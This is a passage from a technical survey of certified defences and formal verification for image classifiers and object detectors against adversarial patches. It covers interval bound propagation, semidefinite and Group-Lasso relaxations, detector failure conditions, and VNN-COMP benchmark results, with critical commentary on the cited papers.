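Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, repeated the calculation, and they describe the result as the first certified defence against patches. Their attacker may put a square patch anywhere, even on top of the object, and fill it with any values between 0 and 1. For each position l and each wrong label y, IBP gives a lower bound m(y, l) on the correct class's score minus the score of y. The verifier keeps the worst value,

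m(y) = min over all positions l of m(y, l),

and the proof succeeds if m(y) is positive for every wrong label. The same proof covers any smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the square's pixels as they were.

An n × n patch can occupy (N − n + 1)² positions in an N × N image. A 5 × 5 patch therefore has 576 possible positions on a 28 × 28 MNIST digit and 784 on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph. For each position, IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so certifying one CIFAR-10 photograph takes about as much as classifying 1,568. Chiang and colleagues considered this acceptable for testing, because each image is certified only once.

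### Training on a sample of positions

Training takes more computation. IBP proves little about an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained theirs on the pessimistic scores that IBP produces, which requires hundreds of interval passes for every image at every step. They noticed that most of those passes contribute nothing, because the worst-case bound for each wrong label comes from a single patch position. Ten labels therefore need at most ten positions, but the trainer doesn't know in advance which ones.

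Two shortcuts avoid computing the training loss over every patch position. Random training picks a few positions at random. Guided training uses a second network, a U-Net, to predict the margin at every position from the image. It then draws one position for each label, favouring those with low predicted margins. Both methods may leave the worst position out of the loss, but the final verification still checks every position.

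The table shows accuracies in percent for 5 × 5 patches and training time in hours on one graphics processor. All rows except the last are averages over three small networks.

| Positions used in training | MNIST clean | MNIST certified | Hours | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 60.4 | 8.4 | 33.5 | 22.0 | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 96.9 | 24.1 | 0.4 | 43.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
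| 10 random | 95.6 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 38.8 | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 95.0 | 53.1 | 2.6 | 37.9 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| 20 random, large network | – | – | – | 47.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |

Training on all positions gives the best certified accuracy for a given network, but when training time is fixed, sampling positions does better because the time saved can be used to train a larger network. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their large network on every position would take 15 days. Guided training usually did slightly better than random training, though not for the large network with 5 × 5 patches.

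Networks are much easier to certify against smaller patches. For 2 × 2 patches, the small networks averaged 91.5% certified accuracy on MNIST and 39.9% on CIFAR-10, and the large network reached 51.9% on CIFAR-10.

The certified accuracy is close to the trained networks' true accuracy under attack. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the certified networks on 400 images from each dataset, accuracy was only 2 to 4 percentage points above the certified figure. However, the method lowers accuracy on images without patches. The large network classifies about 89% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly after ordinary training, but 47.8% after training against 5 × 5 patches. Without a defence, patches of the same size cut a classifier's accuracy from 66.5% to 0.4%.

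A network trained on square patches keeps much of its robustness against other shapes of the same area. For 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, the large network's certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds and 29.0% for straight lines. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. Each new shape requires separate proofs over all positions.

Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. Other defences soon surpassed their results by changing the classifier's design. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), Metzen and Yatsura report 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10. Their system processes all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds.

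### The position as a variable

Checking every position of a single patch takes computation proportional to the number of positions, which grows roughly with the area of the image. Nakagawa and colleagues, who set out to avoid this enumeration, argue that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible attack locations, which is wrong for a single patch. The number of cases grows much faster when several patches can appear at once. A 28 × 28 image contains 196 non-overlapping 2 × 2 squares, so there are 196 ways to attack one of them and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to attack ten.

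In their method, the attacker alters up to k fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels. Write d for the difference between the altered image and the original, and d_g for the part of d inside group g. The attack set is

‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε·G_g for every group g, with Σ G_g = k and each G_g equal to 0 or 1.

The L2 norm ‖d_g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes in the group. It can be at most ε when G_g = 1 and must be zero when G_g = 0. The verifier searches for the lowest margin over d and G together, so one calculation covers both the content and the position of the patch.

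If each ReLU is encoded in the usual way, with a binary variable for whether it is on or off, this is an exact mixed-integer program. The program also has one binary variable per group, and the total is far too many for any sizable network. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU variables with a semidefinite relaxation, which bounds products of the network's values as well as the values themselves.

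### From products to a semidefinite program

A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies three conditions exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the first two select the larger of them. The difficulty lies in the products y² and yz. To handle them, collect a 1 and every value in the network, from the pixels to the class scores, in a long vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ. Its entries are all the pairwise products, and the row that belongs to the 1 holds the values themselves. Write P[y] for the entry that represents y and P[xy] for the entry that represents the product xy. For a ReLU layer with input x, weights W and bias b, the three conditions become

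P[y] ≥ 0, P[y] ≥ W·P[x] + b, and P[y²] = W·P[xy] + b·P[y],

all of which are linear in the entries of P. Known limits l and u on a value x also fit this form. Because (x − l)(x − u) cannot be positive between the limits,

P[x²] ≤ (l + u)·P[x] − l·u.

A matrix P has the form vvᵀ exactly when it has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. In the true matrix, aᵀPa is the square of a weighted sum of the network's values, so it cannot be negative. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it. The matrix from any real run of the network still satisfies the remaining conditions, but so do some matrices that no run could produce.

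The verifier then minimises the margin subject to these conditions, the pixel range [0, 1] and the attack set. The margin is linear in the entries for the class scores, and only the group choices G are still binary, so the problem is a mixed-integer semidefinite program (MISDP).

A small example shows what the products add. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1] and consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

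The true maximum is 2, but the linear bounds allow a value of 3. Each ReLU input z ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which equals 3 when x₁ = 1.

In the semidefinite version, y² = yz implies (y − z/2)² = z²/4. Positive semidefiniteness then gives P[y] ≤ (P[z] + √P[z²])/2 for each ReLU. The two values of P[z²] sum to 2P[x₁²] + 2P[x₂²], which is at most 4, so their square roots sum to at most 2√2. The whole expression is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The matrix constraint partly accounts for the fact that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both be large at once, while bounding each ReLU with separate lines does not account for it at all.

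### Removing the group choices

The binary choices G still slow the solver down, so Nakagawa and colleagues propose three convex sets to replace the attack set. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and solvers can search such sets without branching.

| Relaxation | Condition on the change d |
|---|---|
| Full-Group | ‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε for every group g |
| L2 | ‖d‖₂ ≤ kε |
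| Group-Lasso | Σ ‖d_g‖₂ ≤ kε, summed over all groups |

Full-Group lets the attacker alter every group at once. The L2 version caps the total change, regardless of group. Group-Lasso is named after a statistical method that penalises the same sum to keep most groups at zero.

All three relaxations are sound. Any change d in the attack set alters at most k groups, each with norm at most ε, so it satisfies the Full-Group condition. The group norms therefore sum to at most kε, which is the Group-Lasso condition. By the triangle inequality, ‖d‖₂ is no larger than this sum, so it is also at most kε, which is the L2 condition. Each relaxed set therefore contains the attack set, so a classifier proved safe on any of the relaxed sets is also safe on the attack set.

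The triangle inequality also shows that the Group-Lasso set lies inside the L2 set, so Group-Lasso is always at least as tight. The L2 set is looser than necessary when k exceeds 1. Because the groups do not overlap, ‖d‖₂² equals the sum of the squared group norms, which is at most kε², so a radius of √k·ε would be enough. For k = 10, that is about 3.2ε, less than a third of the 10ε that Nakagawa and colleagues allow.

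### When Group-Lasso is as tight as possible

The tightest convex set around an attack set is its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of its members. For k = 1, and leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the Group-Lasso set is exactly this hull. To see why, take any d with Σ‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε. For each group that d changes, let e_g be the attack that alters only that group, in the direction of d_g, with the full strength ε. Then

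d = Σ (‖d_g‖₂/ε)·e_g,

and the weights add up to at most 1. Any weight left over goes to the unaltered image. So d is a weighted average of permitted attacks. The Group-Lasso set is itself convex and contains every permitted attack, so it cannot be smaller than the hull either.

This equality does not hold when pixel values are bounded. Suppose each group is a single pixel, two pixels have brightness 0.95, the maximum brightness is 1, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who may alter only one pixel can add at most 0.05 to the total brightness. Group-Lasso also permits raising both pixels by 0.05, which adds 0.1.

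For k above 1, Group-Lasso is too generous even without pixel limits. With k = 2 it lets the attacker spend the whole budget of 2ε on one group, although no permitted attack changes a group by more than ε. Imposing the Full-Group condition as well removes these cases. The combined set,

‖d_g‖₂ ≤ ε for every g, and Σ ‖d_g‖₂ ≤ kε,

is the convex hull for every k, again before pixel limits. The ratios ‖d_g‖₂/ε now lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most k. Any such list of ratios is a weighted average of lists that contain only zeros and at most k ones, and each of those lists corresponds to a permitted attack. The extra condition needs no binary variables, but Nakagawa and colleagues test the two conditions only separately.

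Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, prove a matching result for an attacker who may overwrite any t pixels with any colours. Their hull takes the pixel limits fully into account. For colour channel j of pixel i, let δᵢⱼ be the size of the change divided by the largest change that the pixel range allows in that direction. The hull contains every valid image with

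Σᵢ maxⱼ δᵢⱼ ≤ t.

The same theorem applies to a patch that completely overwrites t groups of pixels if i indexes the groups and j indexes the colour values within each group. It is therefore the counterpart of Group-Lasso for patches with unrestricted content.

The hull is also useful in linear methods such as CROWN, which end by minimising a weighted sum of pixels. To minimise that sum over the hull, the verifier computes the most that each pixel could lower it and adds up the t largest reductions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared this rule with a looser one that multiplies the largest reduction by t, the same error that occurs in Group-Lasso without a limit for each group. With the looser rule, the verifier proved far fewer cases for t above 1, and for t above 4 it did worse than when every pixel in the tested region could change freely. The missing limit is therefore a likely weakness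 in Nakagawa and colleagues' tests with k = 10.

### A small gap on very small images

To measure what each relaxation loses, Nakagawa and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 5 × 5 pixels, because the exact methods needed too much computation on full-size digits. They used k = 1, groups of four pixels, a single wrong label as the target, and networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons. These networks classify only 44% to 53% of the shrunken digits correctly.

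On 50 images with ε = 0.1, replacing the attack set with Group-Lasso weakened the bound by an average of 0.34% compared with the MISDP. The L2 relaxation weakened it by 20.76%, and Full-Group by 92.82%. On the largest network, the MISDP took 115.84 seconds and Group-Lasso took 0.081 seconds.

The 0.34% measures only the additional loss from removing the group choices from the MISDP. Nakagawa and colleagues sometimes call the MISDP exact, but it already relaxes every ReLU by dropping the rank condition, so the distance to the true worst-case margin could be much larger. The hull argument also implies that the additional loss should be small for k = 1. If the margin were a linear function of the pixels, it would reach its minimum over the hull at a permitted attack, and the loss would come from pixel limits alone.

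The speed comparison is also weak, because the MISDP that took 115.84 seconds to solve has only five possible attacked groups. The grouping rule used by Nakagawa and colleagues divides a 5 × 5 image into five groups: four 2 × 2 squares and one group for the nine remaining pixels. Once the attacked group is known, the MISDP becomes an ordinary semidefinite program of about the same size as the Group-Lasso one. Solving five of these, one per group, should take less than half a second and would give exactly the MISDP's answer. Full-size digits would require 196 semidefinite programs per image, so Group-Lasso would save more time there, but Nakagawa and colleagues do not report running times for them.

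### Verification rates on full-size digits

They then compared the relaxations with three established verifiers on MNIST, using two network designs. FCNNa has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and FCNNb has three of 100 each. For each design, they tested one network trained normally and one trained adversarially, on 100 images each. Bounded-MILP is a complete mixed-integer method, and CROWN-IBP combines CROWN and IBP bounds. The table gives the percentage of images each method verified with k = 1 and groups of four pixels.

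| Method | FCNNa ordinary, ε = 0.02 | FCNNa adversarial, ε = 0.10 | FCNNb ordinary, ε = 0.02 | FCNNb adversarial, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Lasso | 86 | 91 | 69 | 69 |
| L2 | 86 | 70 | 59 | 69 |
| Full-Group | 83 | 70 | 59 | 21 |
| CROWN | 79 | 47 | 84 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 77 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded-MILP | 80 | 70 | 84 | 0 |

The main result is in the second column, where Group-Lasso verified 91% of the images and the older methods verified 70%, 47% and 2%. However, the older methods were probably tested on a harder problem. Nakagawa and colleagues describe them as norm-ball verifiers and do not state which set of altered images these methods were given. The evaluation follows the survey by Li and colleagues, which defines an adversary by a norm ball around the entire image. The perturbations that Nakagawa and colleagues drew for bounded-MILP and IBP also spread across the whole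 image.

The numbers support the same conclusion. A relaxation can prove more of the same claims than a complete method only if the complete method runs out of time, which should rarely happen on the smaller network because it has only 40 hidden ReLUs. If Group-Lasso still proved 21 points more, the two methods were almost certainly covering different sets.

Suppose the older verifiers had to cover changes of up to ε in every pixel. The resulting set contains every attack on a group of pixels with an L2 norm of at most ε, because such an attack never changes a pixel by more than ε. It also contains images at an L2 distance of 28ε, since changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a distance of √784 ε. If a method fails to prove robustness over such a large set, we learn little about how well it would handle one small group.

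Under this reading, the third column is worse for the new method. On the larger network with ordinary training, bounded-MILP and CROWN verified 84% of the images and Group-Lasso 69%. If the older methods covered the larger set of attacks, each of their proofs also rules out the group attacks, so they proved a stronger claim for more images. Nakagawa and colleagues respond that their relaxations help most on difficult images. The images that only Group-Lasso verified had an average margin bound of 1.69, compared with 10.94 for the images that every method verified. This explains which images Group-Lasso helps with, but not why it verified 15 percentage points fewer here. The semidefinite relaxation of the ReLUs probably loses precision over three wide layers, and a more precise description of the attacks cannot make up for that loss.

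A fair comparison would give every method the same attack set. CROWN could process the 196 groups one at a time, since each pass takes little compute, or cover them all at once with a formula. If CROWN's final expression has weights w_g on group g, its lowest value over all one-group attacks is its value on the original image minus ε times the largest ‖w_g‖₂. Nakagawa and colleagues don't report results for either test.

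The percentages also differ from certified accuracy because each verified image is proven safe from only one specified wrong label, whereas Chiang and colleagues rule out all nine. The paper also describes the image size inconsistently. It gives the networks 784 inputs but takes the altered pictures from entries 1 to 256 of the solution, which would fit a 16 × 16 image.

### From a faint change to a printed patch

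The experiments also allow much smaller pixel changes than a printed sticker could make. Turning four black pixels white takes an L2 radius of √4 = 2, and turning a 5 × 5 black patch white takes a radius of 5. The tests used radii of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. Spread evenly over four pixels, a radius of 0.30 changes each one by 0.15, or 38 of 255 brightness steps, and a radius of 0.02 changes each by fewer than 3 steps. The 91% therefore applies to a faint smudge that changes each pixel by about 13 steps. The method allows ε to be set to 2, but the networks would then have to withstand a far stronger attack, and the pixel limits that Group-Lasso handles loosely would matter much more.

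A real patch also need not line up with the grid. A 2 × 2 patch has 729 possible positions on a 28 × 28 image, and only 196 of them match a group exactly. Another 364 straddle two groups, and 169 touch four. Covering them all with the fixed grid requires k = 4, which lets the attacker alter any four groups anywhere in the image. The proof must then cover about 60 million combinations instead of 729 positions, which makes it much harder than it needs to be.

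Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed partition may not capture the shape of real patches, and they tested only fully connected networks on small images. They add that the grouping can exclude places where nobody could put a sticker, such as the sky. Overlapping groups would address the shape problem more directly. For a single patch, one can write d as a sum of parts, one for each position, and cap the sum of their norms at ε. The hull argument still holds, but every position requires extra variables.

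Chiang and colleagues' older method therefore covers any patch content, any position and every wrong label, which is much closer to the physical attack. Their networks are less accurate on clean images as a result, while Nakagawa and colleagues verify networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

### Between one position and all positions

Covering all positions at once has a cost that the convex hull does not remove. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with brightness 0.25, and the margin is

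m = c − Σᵢ ReLU(2pᵢ − 1).

When every pixel is 0.25, every ReLU outputs 0. If the attacker may change one pixel, the lowest margin is c − 1. A verifier that fixes the position relaxes only one ReLU and finds this value exactly. A verifier that leaves the position open must relax all 784, because any pixel might change. The upper line for each ReLU is pᵢ, which equals 0.25 even at unchanged pixels, so the bound drops to c − 196.75. The verifier loses nearly all its precision in this first-layer relaxation, even though it describes the attack set exactly.

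Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observed this effect. They computed one bound over all positions for an attacker who controls a single pixel, and compared the results with those of a complete verifier on the first 100 images of each test set. For a fully connected MNIST network, the single bound proved 94 of the 97 robust images safe. For a small convolutional MNIST network it proved 36 of 95 safe, and for the largest one, 0 of 94. For the CIFAR-10 network it proved none of the 61 robust images safe.

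Training can reduce the problem, as Chiang and colleagues showed for attackers who control a small number k of scattered pixels. Each first-layer neuron's interval allows for changes to the k inputs with the largest weights, and ordinary IBP computes the bounds for the later layers. A fully connected network trained this way reached 90.8% certified accuracy on MNIST against changes to any four pixels, which covers every position of a 2 × 2 patch in one pass. Convolutional networks reached only 75.9%, because each small filter reads only a few pixels and the bound allows for four changed pixels in every filter's window at the same time.

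A verifier can also test a region that covers many attacks and split it only if the proof fails. CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, does this with overlapping sets of up to 200 pixels, chosen so that every combination of t altered pixels falls inside at least one set. Using the convex hull in each region made CoVerD about three times as fast on its hardest problems.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem more flexibly. Each subproblem specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of altered pixels that must fall inside it. If the bound doesn't prove a subproblem safe, the program either fixes the position of one more altered pixel or splits the set into smaller ones. It passes subproblems it cannot split further to an exact solver. Five altered pixels in a 28 × 28 image can be placed in about 2.4 × 10¹² combinations, yet the program verified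 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool. A proof for any five pixels covers a 2 × 2 patch in every position, but not a 5 × 5 patch, which has 25 pixels.

Single patches have far fewer positions to cover, so the same strategy should suit them. A 6 × 6 window contains four positions of a 5 × 5 patch, and 196 such windows cover all 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. Each proof must allow for 36 free pixels instead of 25, and only windows whose proofs fail need splitting. Chiang and colleagues tried a related shortcut in training, merging the intervals of 16 neighbouring positions after the first layer. This cut one network's training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours for 5 × 5 patches on MNIST, but certified accuracy fell from 59.7% to 38.3%.

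## Stating detector failures as verification queries

A verifier needs a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the network's output. For a classifier, the output condition is that the margin stays positive. A detector's failures are harder to state because it returns a variable-length list of boxes. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) expresses these failures as logical conditions and adds layers to the network so that α,β-CROWN can check them much as it checks a classifier's margin.

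### Three conditions on a list of boxes

An image contains g real objects with true boxes G₁, G₂ and so on, and the detector returns d boxes D₁, D₂ and so on. The class of a box B is c(B), and τ is the minimum IoU a predicted box needs to count as correct, usually 0.5. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

Misdetection means that the detector returns fewer boxes than there are objects, or that some object has no predicted box close enough to it:

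Q₁: g > d, or ∃i ∀j: IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ.

Misclassification is broader, because a well-placed box with the wrong label no longer counts:

Q₂: g > d, or ∃i ∀j: [IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ or c(Gᵢ) ≠ c(Dⱼ)].

Overdetection swaps the roles of the two lists. The detector returns too many boxes, or some predicted box corresponds to no real object:

Q₃: d > g, or ∃j ∀i: [IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ or c(Gᵢ) ≠ c(Dⱼ)].

A detector is robust to one of these failures on a given image if no image in the perturbation set satisfies the failure's condition. Any image in the set that satisfies it is an attack.

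An example image contains a pedestrian and a stop sign, so g = 2, and the detector finds both when the image is unaltered. The table shows which conditions hold after each of four attacks.

| Effect of the attack | Misdetection | Misclassification | Overdetection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian's box disappears | yes | yes | no |
| The pedestrian's box disappears and a "car" appears on empty road | yes | yes | yes |
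| The pedestrian's box stays but its label changes to "car" | no | yes | yes |
| The detector reports the pedestrian twice | no | no | yes |

When the pedestrian's box disappears and a phantom car appears, the detector still returns two boxes, so the error can't be found by comparing counts. Misdetection holds because no box overlaps the pedestrian, and overdetection holds because the phantom car overlaps neither real object. When the detector returns a duplicate box for the pedestrian, every box matches a real object, so the error can be found only by comparing counts.

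The definitions can miss a lost object in crowded scenes because they let one predicted box match two objects. Suppose two pedestrians have true boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, so their IoU is 0.67. An attack removes one of the two predicted boxes, and the remaining box fits the first pedestrian exactly. That box also has an IoU of 0.67 with the second, so both pedestrians have a match. Misdetection still holds because there is one box for two objects. But if the attack also creates a phantom box elsewhere, the counts are equal and misdetection becomes false, although the detector has lost a pedestrian. Ordinary recall avoids this by letting each predicted box count for only one object, and the formal condition would need the same rule.

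### The IoU test as extra layers

These conditions refer to the IoU, which the detector itself does not compute, and most verifiers cannot handle the division in it. Elboher and colleagues avoid the division by multiplying both sides of the inequality by the union. If I is the area of the intersection and U the area of the union, then I/U > τ exactly when

z = I − τU > 0.

This z does for a box what the margin does for a label.

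The extra layers compute z from the predicted box. Let (x, y) be the top-left corner of a box, w its width and h its height, with subscript t for the true box and p for the predicted one. The intersection has width

max(0, min(xₜ + wₜ, xₚ + wₚ) − max(xₜ, xₚ)),

and the same formula with y and h gives its height. Multiplying the two gives I, and U = wₜhₜ + wₚhₚ − I. The true box is fixed, so its four numbers enter as constants. For two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels that sit 20 pixels apart horizontally, z = 8,000 − 0.5 × 12,000 = 2,000, and the prediction passes. If they are also 20 pixels apart vertically, z = 6,400 − 0.5 × 13,600 = −400, and it fails.

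The areas I and wₚhₚ are each products of two quantities that depend on the image, so a verifier has to bound products as well as ReLUs. Elboher and colleagues describe the encoding as using only subtraction and multiplication by known constants, which is true of the last step but not of these areas. α,β-CROWN could bound such products by then because its developers had extended its branch and bound from ReLU networks to general nonlinear functions (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*).

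The products also weaken the completeness claim. Elboher and colleagues prove that their procedure is complete if the underlying verifier is. But products, unlike ReLU networks, can't be reduced to a finite number of on-or-off cases, and branch and bound may never stop splitting if the smallest possible z is exactly zero.

Misclassification needs a second query, which checks that the label stays correct, as for any classifier. The program first tries to violate each property with an attack, then tries quick bounds on both, and finally runs the complete verifier on each with a time limit that doubles until it has an answer. It reports the detector safe only if both queries succeed. Checking position and label separately is equivalent to checking them together when the detector predicts a single box, but it would be unsound with several boxes, because one box could have the right position and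 another the right label, and both queries would succeed although no box was correct.

### One object and one box

Elboher and colleagues tested only detectors that return a single box for an image with a single object, because detectors for several objects rely on post-processing, including NMS, which they did not formalise. They left the general case to future work.

The restriction removes most of what distinguishes a detector from a classifier. With g = d = 1, the counts always agree, and "some" and "every" mean the same thing. The network cannot return an empty list, so the pedestrian's box in the example above could move or change its label but never disappear. "Misdetection" then means that the one box has moved too far. Elboher and colleagues treat overdetection as the same query as misdetection, although under their own formula, which includes the label, overdetection coincides with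 misclassification.

Three small detectors were trained, each with two or three convolutional layers, two or three fully connected layers, and separate outputs for the box and the class.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Approximate parameters | Mean IoU on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-OD, one digit placed at random on black | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2 million | 0.864 |
| LARD, runways seen from approaching aircraft | 224 × 224 | 1 | 17 million | 0.52 |
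| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2 million | 0.732 |

The perturbation set was a norm ball that let each pixel change by at most ε. For each dataset, testing 17 values of ε on the first 100 images gave 1,700 queries, all with τ = 0.5. As expected, proofs became more common as ε shrank.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with the attacker. The norm ball contains the original image, so a box that is already badly placed counts as unsafe at any ε. The runway detector's mean IoU is just above the 0.5 threshold, so some of its boxes may fail without any perturbation. In the traffic-sign results at ε = 0.0001, the number of proofs fell from 100 to 84 and then 55 as τ rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7. A change that small should barely move a box, and with a mean IoU of 0.732, many boxes must have been close to or below 0.7 before any perturbation. At ε = 0.01, counterexamples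 rose from 4 to 28 and 58 over the same thresholds.

### More counterexamples but fewer proofs than IBP

Elboher and colleagues also compared their method on digits and runways with one by Cohen and colleagues, which uses intervals to bound the network's output and then the IoU. The "optimal" versions of that method compute tighter IoU bounds than the "simple" ones. Each query had a five-minute time limit.

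| Method | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted | Runways, proved | Runways, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, simple IoU bounds | 102 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| IBP, optimal IoU bounds | 182 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP, simple IoU bounds | 207 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP, optimal IoU bounds | 240 | 0 | 263 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN with extra layers | 183 | 240 | 135 | 259 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their method solves about 70% more queries than the best alternative. The whole advantage comes from finding counterexamples, which the interval methods do not look for. The best interval method completes many more proofs than theirs on both datasets and takes about 0.01 seconds per query, while theirs takes 2.73 seconds on digits and 1.61 on runways.

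The complete verifier surprisingly proved less than the quick bound, and the running times suggest that something stopped it early. At an average of 2.73 seconds, the 680 digit queries would take about 31 minutes in total, enough for only six to run to the five-minute limit. But 257 ended without an answer, so either the average excludes these or nearly all of them stopped long before the limit.

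The runway figures are also inconsistent. The last row, which has 286 unknowns, adds up to 680 queries instead of the 720 in every other row. The text gives 434 solved runway queries, 40 more than the table's 394, so one of the two entries in the table is probably too low.

The two kinds of method work better together. If both were run on the same 680 digit queries and every proof is sound, at least 240 queries are safe and at least 240 are unsafe, which leaves at most 200 undecided. The share of safe queries is therefore between 35% and 65%. This share combines queries with many values of ε, so it is not a worst-case recall for any one attacker.

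Turning this into a patch query would require changing only the input condition, not z. However, a 5 × 5 patch has 86² = 7,396 positions on a 90 × 90 image. At 2.73 seconds per position, one image would take more than five and a half hours, and the wide pixel ranges inside a patch would probably make each query harder.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has given developers of verification tools a common set of problems. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer chooses the images, the perturbations and the time limits, which can total no more than six hours. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and their developers must fix the settings before the final instances become public.

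Each specification describes a counterexample by giving ranges for the inputs and conditions on the outputs that amount to a failure. If no input satisfies the description, the property is proved. The format allows alternatives joined by "or" for both inputs and outputs, so it can already express a patch at any position by listing one set of pixel ranges for each position.

Under the competition's scoring, one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a failure must supply an input that triggers it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. They then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A tool can therefore get 100 without proving anything. Two did so in 2023 on a YOLO benchmark from Collins Aerospace, where each found six counterexamples and no proofs.

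### Two free numbers in CCTSDB-YOLO

The same competition included a small traffic-sign detector in a benchmark called CCTSDB-YOLO, named after a Chinese collection of traffic-sign photographs. It was one of four new benchmarks that the organisers ran in 2023 but did not count towards the ranking. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers had still not obtained a description of it a year later. The report lists a network of about 100,000 parameters with convolutional layers and max-pooling, and an "effective input dimension" of 2.

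If that figure is right, CCTSDB-YOLO does not test patches whose pixels can take any colour, because only two numbers vary in each instance and the colour of a single pixel takes three. The two numbers could be the horizontal and vertical position of a patch with a fixed design, which would fit a road-sign benchmark well, but they could equally be, for example, brightness and contrast.

In 2023, α,β-CROWN proved 11 instances and found counterexamples for 28. If the two input numbers give the position of a fixed patch, the 28 counterexamples also hold for patches of the same size that can have any content, but the 11 proofs show only that this one design fails wherever it is placed. Showing that doesn't strictly require a verifier, because a 64 × 64 image has at most 4,096 whole-pixel positions and one could run the network on each of them.

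Few tool developers have attempted the CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark. Since 2024, a benchmark has needed votes from at least half of the participants to enter the regular track, and CCTSDB-YOLO was in the extended track in both 2024 and 2025. According to the tool descriptions in the competition reports (Brix et al.; Kaulen et al.), only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT attempted it in either year.

### Candidate boxes and the final output in TinyYOLO

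The competition's other small detector benchmark, listed as YOLO, appears to be the cut-down YOLOv2, or TinyYOLO, that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its results look different from those for CCTSDB-YOLO. In 2023, α,β-CROWN proved 63 instances and PyRAT 41, and no tool found a valid counterexample. NNV received 41 penalties, which must have been for reporting failures without valid counterexamples, since no valid counterexample contradicted a proof.

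The contrast does not show that TinyYOLO is the more robust detector, because the proposers choose the instances. For a benchmark of transformer-based image classifiers in the same competition, they removed every image on which an attack succeeded. Selecting instances this way also makes unsound tools harder to detect. On those transformers, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 79 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers learned of a flaw in Marabou's results only afterwards. A tool that returned "proved" for every instance would also have had a perfect score on YOLO in 2023, unless one of the unsolved instances has a counterexample that no tool found.

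The YOLO property requires only that at least one raw candidate box predicts the object with enough confidence before NMS. This is weaker than a guarantee about the detector's final output, because NMS can delete the candidate that satisfied the property. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels. Candidate A is 15 pixels too far to the right, with a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.74 with the object. The attacker raises the score of candidate B, which is 35 pixels too far to the right, to 0.8. The raw property still holds, because A's score and position are unchanged. But B's IoU with A is 0.67, so NMS with an overlap limit of 0.5 keeps B and deletes A. B's IoU with the object is only 0.48, so the detector misses the object at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

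Conversely, a counterexample to the raw property does not always mean that the detector has failed. If the query covers only the candidates that found the object in the original image, an attack may suppress all of them while a neighbouring candidate detects the object instead, so the final output still contains a good box.

The "at least one" condition also makes the property harder to prove. The simplest method is to find a single candidate whose lowest possible score stays above the threshold, but this can fail even when the property is true. Suppose a patch can suppress either of two candidates but never both at once. One candidate always survives, so the property holds, but each candidate's lowest possible score is below the threshold. The verifier has to analyze the two scores together, and for a query about the final output it would also have to track which boxes NMS deletes.

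## Bounding box overlap in runway detectors

A verifier that has limits on where a detector may place a box must still turn them into a limit on the intersection over union (IoU). This step can make a proof fail even when the limits on the box are exact, because IoU is a ratio of two areas that depend on the same edges. Much of the work on this step comes from aviation. During landing, a camera has to find the runway, and a second program then estimates the aircraft's position from the contents of the box, so a correct label is of little use if the box is in the wrong place.

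### One edge in two areas

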